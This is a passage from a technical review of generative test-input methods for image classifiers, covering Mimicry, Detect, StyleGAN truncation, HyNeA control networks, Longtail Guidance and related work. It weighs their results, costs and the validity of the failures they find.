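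Mimicry's images were closer to a tie than either rival's on every dataset, although its lead over Sinvad on handwritten digits could be due to chance. Its escape ratio was at most 1% on the four sets of small images and 7% on ImageNet, while Sinvad's was 30% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ImageNet. These results are good evidence that mixing style codes keeps a search between the two intended classes, but weaker evidence of real failures, because human raters often could not recognise the original class in Mimicry's ImageNet images.

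A search of 15,000 trials took about 80 seconds on the small images and about seven minutes on ImageNet images of 128 × 128 pixels. The same search with Stable Diffusion would take about eight hours, at 1.9 seconds per image.

### Changing one feature at a time

Mimicry changes many features at once, so a tester who finds a failure doesn't know which change caused it. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) address this in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* with Detect, a tool that changes individual channels in StyleGAN. Channels are numbers that come from the style code and act directly on each layer. The generator in their face experiments has 9,088 channels, many of which each affect one visible feature, such as eyebrow height or the presence of glasses.

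Detect first estimates how strongly each channel affects the classifier's confidence and keeps up to 15 channels per early or middle layer and five per fine layer. It then changes each channel by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers confidence and records those that cause a large drop. A vision-language model receives the images before and after each change and a map of their difference, and classifies the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task.

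If the change is irrelevant, such as raised eyebrows when the classifier is checking for glasses, the classifier's answer should not depend on it, so Detect records a failure. If the change is relevant, Detect adjusts it by hill climbing, a search that keeps any small step that helps, until it finds roughly the smallest change that flips the label. The vision-language model then relabels the image, because the correct answer may have changed too.

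Chen and colleagues tried Detect on two glasses classifiers, a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 and a vision transformer named SWAG with only its last layers trained. Both recognise glasses with more than 99% accuracy. Among channels that affected more than one face, irrelevant changes accounted for 86 of the 415 large confidence drops (21%) for the ResNet-50 and 113 of 168 (67%) for SWAG. The ResNet-50 reacted to things like eyebrow height and clothing, and SWAG more to lighting and face width, differences that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

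These are failures only in a weak sense, because Detect counts a 40% drop in the raw score, which does not by itself change a yes-or-no answer. The channels are also not perfectly separate. Chen and colleagues cite a separation score of 0.75 for them, compared with 0.54 for the style codes that Mimicry mixes, so a channel that seems to move only the eyebrows may also alter the glasses slightly.

Chen and colleagues also compared Mimicry with a version of Detect that leaves out the vision-language model and only looks for label changes, using 50 starting codes for each of four tasks. Detect kept much more of the original image, scoring between 0.71 and 0.82 on a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, while Mimicry scored between 0.16 and 0.42. Detect came closer to the boundary for glasses and gender, there was no clear difference for dog breeds, and Mimicry did better at making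 a car detector fail. They suggest that the detector is robust enough to need coarser changes than adjusting one channel can produce.

Detect was also faster, taking 1 to 4 seconds per test, while Mimicry took 12 to 97. These times may exclude channel screening, which took 5.8 seconds in a separate experiment, but Detect would still be faster on all four tasks with that time added.

That speed depends on screening channels with gradients. Detect did this in all these results by backpropagating through the classifier and the generator, which requires white-box access to both. Detect can also screen without gradients, by changing each of the 9,088 channels in turn and running the classifier each time. This took 140 seconds, and the channels it selected lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.58 for the gradient method. The drop varied widely from image to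 image with both methods, but a tester with only black-box access should not expect Detect's published performance.

### Pulling codes back toward the average

Mutation tends to push codes away from what the generator saw in training. StyleGAN has a setting, truncation, that pulls them the other way. It moves a style code $w$ towards the average style code $\bar w$,

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w).$$

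At $\psi = 1$ the code does not change, and at $\psi = 0.6$ it keeps 60% of its distance from the average. Lower values make images more typical and more alike. Chen and colleagues used 0.7 for faces and dogs and 0.5 for cars.

Merabishvili and colleagues measured how truncation affects a search for failures. Their main method truncates the starting code and mixes it with the code of a rival class, as Mimicry does, but with a single mixing weight. A binary search finds the smallest share of the rival code that changes the label. For each setting, they collected 25 label changes, and two people judged whether each image was still a valid example of its class.

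People accepted 11 of 25 handwritten digit images without truncation, 20 of 25 at $\psi = 0.6$, and 17 of 25 at $\psi = 0.5$. The increase from 11 to 20 is hard to attribute to chance, though 0.6 was the best of several settings. On CIFAR-10, the number accepted rose from 13 to 17 at $\psi = 0.6$, which could easily be chance. On clothing images, nearly every image was acceptable at any setting. Truncation also made the accepted digits less varied, reducing the average perceptual distance between them from 0.194 to 0.152.

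They also tried lowering $\psi$ separately for each starting code until it gave a usable image. On digits, this needed about 11 starting codes per accepted failure, compared with 23 at a fixed 0.6 and 46 without truncation. On clothing, it also did better than any fixed setting. But on CIFAR-10 it needed about 20, while a fixed 0.5 needed only seven.

Truncation can also be used alone. The first-flip method keeps the random noise fixed and lowers $\psi$ until the label changes, without using a rival class. In one case, the classifier gave an untruncated digit the intended label although people could not read it. At $\psi = 0.55$ the digit became readable, but the classifier got it wrong. Merabishvili and colleagues state in their abstract that mixing codes finds faults at a higher rate than truncation alone, but this depends on the dataset. On clothing, first-flip needed fewer than four starting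 codes per accepted failure, while the best mixing setting needed about eight. On digits and CIFAR-10, the best mixing settings did better than first-flip.

### When to use this kind of search, and how it breaks down

Trial and selection suits a tester who can't compute gradients and has a small, fast generator. Using gradients takes far fewer trials. Weissl and colleagues train a control network for each image, which needed about 25 classifier evaluations per ImageNet test, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry. They estimate that running Mimicry's search on their diffusion generator would take about 1,150 seconds per test, roughly ten times as long as with StyleGAN.

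In their experiments, one sign of a failing search was change across the whole image. Mimicry often changed the whole picture when the aim was to alter one attribute of a face. GIFTbench mostly degraded driving scenes until the object detector could no longer work properly. Weißl and colleagues saw a milder form of this in Sinvad, which blurred complex images instead of changing what they showed.

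Another sign is drift to unrelated classes. A pizza labelled "jellyfish" is more likely to be a ruined picture than one labelled "plate", which may be a useful failure. Weissl and colleagues measured the escape ratio, the share of tests in which the final label was neither the original class nor the classifier's original second choice. On ImageNet, it was 75% to 84% for GIFTbench and 12% to 52% for Mimicry. GIFTbench's score rewards any wrong label, which partly explains its high ratio. Mimicry's result does not contradict the 7% in its original paper, because Weissl and colleagues gave it a different score to optimise and fewer trials, and calculated the ratio differently.

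A search can also fail to find anything. On face attributes, Mimicry changed the targeted answer in only 1% of tests. Weissl and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a clear target class for a yes-or-no question. Chen and colleagues found that Mimicry stayed far from the boundary for glasses. The two results agree, but they are not independent evidence because the papers share two authors, Weissl and Stocco.

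A tester can check for the first two problems during the search. With a diffusion generator, the tester can measure the code's length, and a length outside the narrow band around 128 is a warning even before anyone looks at an image. With any generator, subtracting the starting image from the current one shows whether the change is confined to one feature or covers the whole frame. The classifier's new label shows whether the search has drifted to a class unrelated to the original.

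## Training a control network for each test image

A tester who has the weights of both the generator and the tested model can calculate which changes will make the model fail, instead of trying random ones. Weissl and colleagues built HyNeA (HyperNet Adaptation) to do this without altering the noise or the prompt, and described it in a January 2026 preprint that they later revised. HyNeA attaches a control network to a frozen generator and trains that network separately for each picture until the tested model changes its answer.

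### How ControlNet steers a frozen generator

HyNeA's control network follows the design of ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) introduced in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They wanted to let people give Stable Diffusion a sketch, a pose or a depth map along with the prompt. Retraining the whole generator on a small set of sketches could make it forget much of what it had learned from billions of images, so they left its weights unchanged.

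Stable Diffusion's denoising network has 25 blocks: 12 that encode, one in the middle and 12 that decode. ControlNet freezes all 25 and adds a trainable copy of the first 13. If a frozen block turns an array $h$ into $F(h)$, the block and its copy $F'$ together compute

$$h_{\text{out}} = F(h) + Z_2\big(F'(h + Z_1(s))\big).$$

Here $s$ is the control signal, such as a sketch converted to an array of the right size. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are zero layers, which are simple layers whose weights all start at zero. The second term is therefore zero at the start of training, and the generator produces the same picture it would produce without the copy.

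A layer whose weights are all zero can still learn. If one weight $w$ in $Z_2$ multiplies a value $b$ from the copied block, the gradient for $w$ is proportional to $b$. Since $b$ is not zero, the first training step gives $w$ a small nonzero value. The copied block gets no gradient in that step, because $w = 0$ cancels its effect on the output, but it gets one from the second step onward.

Zhang, Rao and Agrawala also tried replacing the zero layers with ordinary layers that had random starting weights. The result was about as poor as when they replaced each copied block with a single layer, and they concluded that the random values had ruined the copied weights. *Text2Thermal* (2026), a method for generating thermal images from text, still uses the zero start.

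Each training example for a ControlNet consists of an image, a prompt and a control signal, and the network learns to predict added noise, as the generator did. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala trained a ControlNet for depth maps on 200,000 images, which took five days on one graphics card. A ControlNet trained on only 1,000 images could still generate a recognisable lion. *ControlNet-XS* (2023), a redesigned version, used one million images and needed a separate network for each kind of guidance.

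### Training on the tested model's response

A tester starts with no such triples for failures, so HyNeA trains on the tested model's response to the picture it has just generated:

1. It draws a latent code and generates a picture with the frozen generator. On ImageNet and driving scenes, it checks that the tested model finds the requested class.
2. It converts the tested model's output into a control signal.
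3. It generates the picture again with the control network attached. The first time, the zero layers make the result identical to the original.
4. It computes a loss from the finished picture and the tested model's response to it.
5. It carries the gradient back through the tested model and every denoising step, and changes only the control network's weights.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the prediction changes or the steps run out.

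For a classifier, the loss is

$$L = \lVert x - x_{\text{orig}} \rVert - \log p_t(x).$$

The first term is the distance between the current picture $x$ and the original, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. The second term is the cross-entropy, where $p_t(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong class $t$. This term is about 4.6 when the confidence is 1% and 0.7 when it is 50%. The two terms have equal weight.

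For a yes-or-no attribute, the second term pushes towards the opposite answer. For an object detector, it is an average over the five most confident detections, because a detector can return thousands and averaging over all of them would make each one's influence too small to steer the generator.

The distance term keeps the pixels similar, but it doesn't guarantee that the picture still shows the same thing. A 256 × 256 colour picture has 196,608 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1, brightening the whole picture by 0.1 gives a distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{196{,}608} \approx 44$. Removing a pair of glasses that covers 5% of the picture, with an average change of 0.3 there, gives a distance of only $0.3 \times \sqrt{9{,}830} \approx 30$. The distance term therefore penalises removing the glasses less than making the photograph slightly brighter.

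A ControlNet takes a control signal laid out like an image, but an ImageNet classifier returns a list of 1,000 numbers. HyNeA adds a control projector, which passes such a list through a trainable linear layer and reshapes the result to match the latent code. If the model's output has a spatial layout, the projector uses convolutions to preserve it. HyNeA's control network only has to work for one picture, so it doesn't need the many examples that a ControlNet uses to learn how different signals should lead to different pictures.

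ControlNet training handles one denoising step at a time, but HyNeA's gradient passes through all the steps. Storing the intermediate values of every step would take a lot of memory, so HyNeA uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of those values and recomputes the rest when the gradient calculation needs them. This saves memory but takes more time.

AdamW, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, updates the weights. The learning rate follows a OneCycle schedule, which raises it from a low value to a peak and then lowers it. Weissl and colleagues set the schedule to 2,500 steps, but the average ImageNet search ended after about 25, so most searches finished in the first 1% of the schedule. OneCycle usually spreads the rise over hundreds of steps, so the starting rate probably matters much more than the peak.

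A noise search can ruin pictures by making the latent code too long. Training a control network avoids this because it leaves the code unchanged. The network can still damage a picture by pushing the values inside the generator too far, which happens when the learning rate is too high.

### What the experiments found

Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry, which mixes StyleGAN codes, and GIFTbench, which mutates diffusion noise. They used three tasks:

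- **ImageNet:** three classifiers, including a WideResNet-50, on ten classes: six kinds of shark, ray and goldfish, plus cocks, hens, teddy bears and pizzas.
- **Faces:** a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They tested ten of these, such as eyeglasses, smiling and big nose.
- **Driving:** the object detector YOLOv8 on generated street scenes, with five classes of object.

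They collected ten test cases per class or attribute for each method and allowed the two competing methods about 2,700 evaluations of the tested model per case. Weißl and colleagues had designed Mimicry to find near-ties, so the comparison used a version that optimised HyNeA's loss instead. The table's ImageNet rows are for the WideResNet-50. Similarity is MS-SSIM, which compares the structure of two pictures at several scales and equals 1 when they are identical.

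| Task | Method | Predictions changed | Similarity to original | Evaluations per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | HyNeA | 100% | 0.76 | 25 | 94 |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 82% | 0.21 | 2,498 | 109 |
| ImageNet | GIFTbench | 100% | 0.56 | 700 | 206 |
| Faces | HyNeA | 100% | 0.90 | 30 | 221 |
| Faces | Mimicry | 1% | 0.50 | 2,673 | 52 |
| Faces | GIFTbench | 47% | 0.76 | 1,796 | 1,217 |
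| Driving | HyNeA | 100% | 0.74 | 6 | 113 |
| Driving | GIFTbench | 72% | 0.61 | 232 | 175 |

HyNeA changed the prediction in every case, including with the other two ImageNet classifiers, and kept the image closer to the original than either of the other methods did. Changing the random seed made no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that using gradients makes the search more reliable and alters the image less. The comparison with GIFTbench on ImageNet is weaker because GIFTbench supports only two of the ten classes, pizza and teddy bear.

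Weissl and colleagues call the share of changed predictions a "misclassification rate", but a changed prediction is only a candidate failure, because the generated image may no longer show the original class. People judged that about 79% of a sample of HyNeA's ImageNet images still showed the original class, compared with 29% for Mimicry and 46% for GIFTbench.

The rate in the driving result is the share of the five most confident detections whose class changed. Detectors of this type usually produce several overlapping boxes around one object before a later step removes the duplicates, so all five detections may belong to the same car. A rate of 100% could therefore mean that the detector got only one object wrong.

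Weissl and colleagues also present the escape ratio, the share of labels that change to a third class, as evidence of control. With the WideResNet-50, HyNeA's ratio was 0%, far below those of Mimicry and GIFTbench. The comparison with Mimicry is informative because both methods aimed at a particular wrong class, but the comparison with GIFTbench is less so because GIFTbench had no target class.

Targeting one class also limits what a tester can find. HyNeA changed every WideResNet-50 prediction to the classifier's second choice, so it found only confusions that the classifier's scores already suggest, such as mistaking one kind of shark for another. A tester who is more worried about an unlikely mistake can set a different target in the loss, although the search may then have to change the image more.

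### Fewer evaluations but similar running time

HyNeA needed 17 to 25 evaluations per ImageNet case, depending on the classifier, but took about as long as Mimicry. With the WideResNet-50, it used about 99 times fewer evaluations, but each took about 86 times longer (3.7 seconds, compared with 0.04 for Mimicry). Each HyNeA evaluation requires a full diffusion run and computing a gradient through all of it, while Mimicry's StyleGAN generates a small image in one pass.

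HyNeA's average time was 14 seconds shorter, but its times had a standard deviation of 99 seconds, so this difference could easily be chance. On faces, HyNeA took more than four times as long as Mimicry, but Mimicry almost never changed the answer there, so its speed is of little use. HyNeA was faster than GIFTbench on all three tasks.

Counting evaluations also favours HyNeA because each of its evaluations provides more information. Mimicry and GIFTbench use only the model's output, while HyNeA also uses a gradient, which shows how to change every weight in the control network. HyNeA can't test a model without gradients, and commercial services that charge for each call, where a low count would be most valuable, normally don't return them. The low count therefore mostly benefits testers who have the weights of a large, slow model.

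Weissl and colleagues estimate that Mimicry would take about 1,250 seconds per face with a diffusion generator, so it would lose its speed advantage on faces too. The estimate is plausible, but they did not run this version, and the estimate assumes that the search would need as many trials with a diffusion model as with StyleGAN.

### Choosing a learning rate

The main setting a tester has to choose is the learning rate. If it is too low, the search takes a long time because each step barely changes the picture. If it is too high, the control network damages the picture before the search can find a subtler change.

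To measure this trade-off, Weissl and colleagues tried nine schedules on each task, with two pictures per class for each. On ImageNet, the slowest schedules took up to 20 minutes per picture. As the rate rose, the time fell quickly and settled below about 200 seconds, but people rated the pictures as less realistic. Starting rates below $10^{-6}$ took longer without making the pictures noticeably better.

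| Task | Starting rate | Peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| Faces | $10^{-5}$ | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Driving | $10^{-4}$ | $4 \times 10^{-3}$ |

The best starting rate differed by a factor of 100 between tasks, so a tester should not copy one from the paper for a new generator or tested model. The tester can instead try several rates on about 20 pictures, each rate three to ten times the last, and choose the one at which the time has stopped falling sharply but the pictures still look good. The table of results leaves out the time this tuning takes. At 100 seconds per picture, a sweep of 180 pictures takes five hours, and the slow schedules would add to that.

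HyNeA may have had an advantage in the comparison because Weissl and colleagues tuned it on the same tasks. For Mimicry, they relied on an earlier study of how quickly its search converges. Tuning probably doesn't explain all of the gap in picture quality, because the gap is large.

To avoid asking people to rate every picture, they suggest using FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between FID and human ratings of realism was 0.82. They used FID to choose rates for the other two tasks. This is reasonable for a first choice, but the correlation comes from a handful of schedules on one task. FID normally needs thousands of pictures to be stable, and each ImageNet schedule had only 20. It also can't detect whether an object has changed, since a realistic picture of a hen gets a good score even if it was supposed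 to show a cock.

### What "dataset-free" means

HyNeA is "dataset-free" only in that its control network needs no training set of failures or control signals. It still needs a generator trained on data to produce the kind of image being tested.

In the driving experiment, HyNeA's own control network was the only part that started without driving data. The generator was a version of Stable Diffusion that other developers had fine-tuned on real road scenes. An ordinary ControlNet controlled the layout, and it had been trained on driving scenes with each region marked as road, car, building and so on. The layout maps it followed came from KITTI, a dataset of real driving images.

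For faces and ImageNet, Weissl and colleagues could download suitable generators. A tester of a medical scanner or a factory camera may not find one, and would then have to collect ordinary images to train one. This is still much easier than collecting failures, because ordinary images exist before anyone knows how the model fails.

Training a control network requires no failure examples if a program can compute the loss from the finished picture. This is true whether a new network is trained for each picture or one network is trained only once. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained one network to adjust the starting noise of a fast diffusion model so that its pictures scored higher on a chosen reward. They report that this kept a substantial part of the quality gained by optimising each picture separately, with a fraction of the computation.

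They wanted better pictures, but the same approach could in principle reward pictures that a tested model gets wrong. If training took five days, as it did for the depth-map ControlNet, that would be enough time for about 4,600 HyNeA searches on ImageNet, assuming similar hardware. A shared network would therefore make sense only for a tester who wants thousands of failures. It might also learn one reliable way to make the model fail and repeat it, whereas HyNeA searches separately for each picture.

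### When the changed answer is correct

In the face experiment, a changed answer doesn't always mean that the tested model has failed, which is a more serious problem than the amount of computation. Suppose the model detects glasses on a generated face, and HyNeA trains its control network until the answer becomes "no glasses". The model has failed if the new picture still shows glasses, but it is right if the glasses have disappeared.

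Weissl and colleagues count every changed answer as a failure. This is sound only if the first answer was right and the attribute has not changed, and neither is certain in the face experiment. The face generator takes no prompt, so nothing specifies whether a face should have glasses, and the program uses the tested model's first answer as the starting point.

Weissl and colleagues add to the doubt by writing that HyNeA can make an attribute appear or disappear "based on its oracle, the SUT" (the system under test, meaning the tested model). If the tested model is the oracle, then $O(x) = f(x)$ by definition and no picture can be a failure. If the attribute really does appear or disappear, HyNeA has edited the picture successfully and the tested model has responded correctly.

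The paper also points out that HyNeA changes only local or relevant parts of a face. This is useful for editing, but it doesn't show that the model failed. If the model is meant to detect glasses, for example, removing them from the image would also change only the area around the eyes. A change in the background that made the model stop detecting glasses would be much better evidence of a fault. The distance term adds to the problem, because removing a small object increases it only slightly.

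About 11% of the answers to questions about other attributes also changed, compared with 8% for GIFTbench, though GIFTbench changed the intended answer in fewer than half of its cases. Some of these unintended changes are to be expected, since a face that looks more masculine may also seem to have less makeup. But a tester can't assume that only the targeted attribute changed.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) had already found that pictures from generative models could pass automatic checks and still be unrecognisable to people or have changed class. Riccio is also one of HyNeA's authors. On the project page, Weissl and colleagues nevertheless write that HyNeA's focused changes "reliably trigger model errors". The human ratings partly support this claim on ImageNet, but raters did not judge the face or driving pictures. The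 same doubt applies to the driving pictures, since a detector may lose confidence in a car because the car now looks less like one.

The 100% rate on faces is therefore good evidence that HyNeA can control the model's answers, but very weak evidence of how many errors it found. The true share of failures could be high for some attributes and close to zero for others. A person can check for glasses or a hat by looking at the picture, but people may disagree about whether even the original face is "chubby" or has a "big nose", so careful inspection may not settle those cases.

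A tester could reduce the problem by changing the loss. For glasses, the loss could penalize pixel changes around the eyes much more heavily, so that the control network has to change the answer by altering other parts of the picture. The search would probably succeed less often, but a change to "no glasses" would be much more likely to be a real failure.

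## Guiding generation with the tested model's own loss or uncertainty

At each denoising step, guidance computes a score for the unfinished image, such as the tested model's uncertainty about it, and shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises the score. It does not use HyNeA's control network, and it generates each image only once.

### Nudging each step

Guidance works by changing the noise prediction. If $S$ is the score, the program replaces the generator's prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ with

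$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - w\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} S ,$$

where $w$ is the guidance strength. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, give this formula for its original use, where $S$ is the logarithm of a classifier's confidence in a class and the aim is to draw that class. A tester can use the tested model's loss or uncertainty as $S$ instead.

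The sampler subtracts the predicted noise, so subtracting the gradient from that prediction adds it to the image. This shifts the estimate of the finished image by $w(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ times the gradient. That factor is $1.5w$ when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25 and about $0.01w$ when it is 0.99, so a gradient of the same size has far more effect early in sampling, before the layout is settled.

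The guidance strength $w$ sets how much plausibility the tester gives up for a higher score $S$. Guidance roughly multiplies the chance of drawing each image by $e^{wS}$. *One CT Unified Model Training Framework to Rule All Scanning Protocols* (2026) uses this weighting, with uncertainty as the score, to generate more varied CT scans. If one image scores 0.5 higher than another, guidance multiplies its relative chance by about 1.6 at strength 1 and 148 at strength 10. At high strengths, guidance will produce images that the generator would almost never draw by itself, including ruined ones.

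The gradient also has to be useful. An ordinary classifier has not been trained on half-denoised images, and Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, note that most guidance methods only work with classifiers that have. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) says that classifiers are often overconfident in the early steps, which makes the gradient vanish. The gradients of uncertainty scores also shrink when the classifier is very confident. With two classes, the gradient of the entropy (defined below) with respect to the classifier's raw output is about 32 times smaller at 99.9% confidence than at 80%.

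*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) gives an example in which a classifier's probabilities are nearly right but its guidance is ineffective, and proves that guidance works if the classifier is also smooth enough. A guided search that finds no failures therefore doesn't show that the model has none.

### Longtail Guidance

In *Generative Data Mining with Longtail-Guided Diffusion*, Hayden, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed Longtail Guidance, the best-known method of this kind for finding images that are hard for a classifier. They tried three scores. Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, is high when the classifier spreads its confidence over many classes. Energy is a similar measure computed from the raw outputs. The third score comes from an "epistemic head", a set of $K$ extra copies of the classifier's last part.

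The copies share the rest of the network. For each training image, only the copy with the smallest error learns from it, so the copies gradually come to differ. The original classifier's weights don't change. If copy $k$ outputs the probabilities $p_k$, the score is

$$H\!\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_k p_k\Big)-\tfrac1K\sum_k H(p_k).$$

Suppose two copies each assign probability 1 to a different class. Their average is an even split with entropy 0.69, each copy's own entropy is 0, and the score is 0.69. If both copies instead split their probability evenly between the two classes, the score is 0. The score therefore distinguishes images on which the copies disagree from images on which every copy is uncertain.

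This distinction matters for testing because people may also find the ambiguous images ambiguous. But Hayden and colleagues wanted training data, and for that purpose they found that the first term alone, which includes both kinds of uncertainty, worked slightly better. A tester looking for real failures would have more reason to keep the second term.

To avoid showing the classifier half-denoised images, the program does the following at each step:

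1. It uses the current noise prediction to estimate the finished latent array.
2. It decodes that estimate into a full-size picture.
3. It gives the picture to the unmodified classifier and computes the score.
4. It carries the gradient back through the classifier, the decoder and one pass of the denoising network.

These estimates look like natural images within the first 10% of steps, while images decoded directly from the noisy array stay visibly noisy for the first 90%. Guidance based on the estimates therefore starts to raise the tested model's uncertainty within the first quarter of the process. Guidance based on the noisy arrays has little effect until the last 5%, when the picture is nearly fixed.

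Longtail Guidance slowed generation from 6.3 images per second to 1.0 on eight H100 processors, mostly because of the decoder. Each guided image therefore took about eight processor-seconds, compared with HyNeA's 94 seconds per ImageNet case on possibly different hardware. But HyNeA continues until the prediction changes, while Longtail Guidance only makes an error more likely.

Hayden and colleagues chose a guidance strength that lowered the classifier's confidence in the intended class but kept it well above zero. They argue that this keeps the images realistic and correctly labelled. The check is partly circular, because it uses the confidence of the model being misled to judge whether the object is still there. They also found that guided images of a class were statistically closer to real images of that class than real images of different classes were to each other. This test is easy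 to pass and could miss many individual images in which the object has changed.

### Training on the guided images

The main experiments tested whether training classifiers on the generated images improved their accuracy on real photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Unguided" means training on the same number of images generated by Stable Diffusion with ordinary prompts, and the last column shows results with the epistemic head.

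| Real test images | No generated images | Unguided | Longtail Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 26.3 | 51.1 | 71.5 |
| Cars | 19.8 | 51.7 | 85.1 |
| Flowers | 74.1 | 78.8 | 90.9 |
| Pets | 6.8 | 57.9 | 82.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | 87.3 | 87.7 | 90.3 |
| ImageNet-A (unusually hard photographs) | 8.7 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| ImageNet-LT, classes with 5 to 19 training images | 40.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |

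These gains are large, but guidance may not have caused all of them. In the first four rows, the unguided prompts included sketches, cartoons and oil paintings, while the Longtail Guidance prompts were always for "a photo of" the class. Longtail Guidance also generated new images throughout training, which Hayden and colleagues found better than generating them all at once.

In their test of guidance strengths on Pets, accuracy was already 76% to 79%, depending on the score, at strength 1, the lowest they tried. The best strengths gave 80% to 82%, and a strength of 200 gave 75% to 79%. Tuning the strength therefore added one to six points of the 24-point gap between the unguided and guided results. A run at strength 0 with the same prompts and schedule would show how much of the rest was due to guidance, but the comparison doesn't include one.

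On ImageNet-LT, accuracy rose by almost ten points on the rare classes but fell from 72.7% to 71.4% on the most common ones. Overall accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 61.5% for unguided images.

### Describing the gaps in words

Hard images are more useful if someone can say what they have in common. Hayden and colleagues used a vision-language model to describe 100 guided and 100 unguided images per class. A program then picked out the words in the guided descriptions that were least similar to any word in the unguided ones, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions and keywords into 40 prompts per class. One prompt describes a red ginger flower with slightly damaged leaves, and another describes a sweet pea whose bud is just opening.

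They tested the prompts by generating new flower images from them without guidance. Training on these images raised accuracy from 74.1% to 84.3%, while images from the hand-written prompts raised it to 78.8%. This is evidence that the descriptions make better training prompts, but only weak evidence that they identify the classifier's gaps. The hand-written prompts included sketches and cartoons, so any detailed description of a photograph might have beaten them. All four example prompts in the paper mention a blurred background, which is common in flower photography.

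A fairer comparison would use descriptions of unguided images, written the same way. To check one suspected gap, a tester could also generate images of flowers with and without damaged leaves and compare the error rates, as Wiles and colleagues did for flies on flowers.

### Learning a prompt that raises the loss

Guidance starts afresh for each image. An earlier method learns a prompt that can be reused. Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, replaced the words of a prompt with a few trainable arrays of numbers, $c$, and used gradients to solve

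$$\max_c\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g(y,c)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

Here $y$ is a known label, $g(y,c)$ is the image generated from that label and the learned prompt $c$, and $L$ is the tested model's loss. For animals, the generator kept the animal from a real photograph and redrew its surroundings. For depth estimation, where the model predicts how far away each part of a scene is, a ControlNet kept the picture consistent with a known depth map. The method therefore needs labelled photographs but no labelled failures.

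The optimiser can raise this loss by finding a picture that matches $y$ but misleads the tested model, or by making the generator stop following $y$. In the second case, which Yeo and colleagues call alignment collapse, the tested model may be right and the label wrong. The pictures they generated from depth maps stopped matching the maps. In their wildlife pictures, the generator kept the original giraffe intact but drew an elephant next to it.

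The elephant appears because adding one raises the loss more than making the giraffe hard to recognise. The wildlife classifier had seven classes. If it gives "elephant" 94% and each other class 1%, its loss for the label "giraffe" is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. If it gives all seven classes equal probability, the loss is only $\ln 7 \approx 1.9$.

Yeo and colleagues changed the goal for these pictures from maximum loss to maximum uncertainty. The optimiser then minimised the average of $-\ln p_i$ over all seven classes, which is 1.9 when the classifier gives every class equal probability and about 4.0 when it is 94% sure of an elephant. A clearly visible second animal now raises this average, unless it belongs to none of the seven classes.

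They used three other constraints:

- **Early stopping** ends the optimisation once the loss reaches a set threshold, before the generator has much chance to abandon the label.
- **SDEdit** starts denoising from a partly noised copy of the original photograph, so the result stays closer to it.
- **CLIP guidance** rewards pictures that resemble a text description or a small set of unlabelled photographs from the conditions where the model will be used.

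These constraints make collapse less likely but do not rule it out. Early stopping and SDEdit visibly improved how well the generated images matched the depth maps. However, Yeo and colleagues could not apply the method to semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, because the ControlNet for that task did not follow its labels closely enough.

### Looking for rare images

A search that never consults the tested model has no incentive to trick it. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, guided a generator towards images that are unusual for their class. They converted images into arrays of features $h$ and fitted a bell-shaped distribution, with mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$, to each class. Apart from terms that are constant within a class, their "hardness score" is

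$$\tfrac12\,(h-\mu_y)^\top\Sigma_y^{-1}(h-\mu_y).$$

It grows as an image moves away from the class average, and fastest in directions where the class varies little. Raising it produced images with unusual viewpoints, zooms, lighting and backgrounds.

Strong guidance again produced poor images, since a ruined image is also far from average. To counter this, Sehwag and colleagues added a second guidance term from a network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. With the two terms weighted equally, generating 5,000 images in the rarest range they timed took 2.8 days on one processor. Generating images at random and keeping only those in that range would have taken 16.8 days. Guidance saved almost no time in a less rare range.

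With a related method in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026), guiding pictures in the opposite direction, towards the class average, made the object larger and more prominent.

A good classifier may label most rare images correctly. But if it gets one wrong, the tester knows that no optimiser adjusted the image to mislead that classifier. The image may still not show the class it was generated to show. Sehwag and colleagues found that the real photographs nearest to their rare images often belonged to another class. They attribute this to poor features for rare images, but some of the images may have looked like the other class.

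### Making two classifiers disagree

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, searched for images that one classifier, $f$, assigns to a class $y$ and another, $g$, does not. Their program maximises

$$p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x)$$

by changing the starting noise and the prompt arrays at each denoising step. Despite its name (Diffusion Guidance for Investigating Networks), it optimises the finished picture over repeated runs, carrying gradients back through the whole denoising process as HyNeA does.

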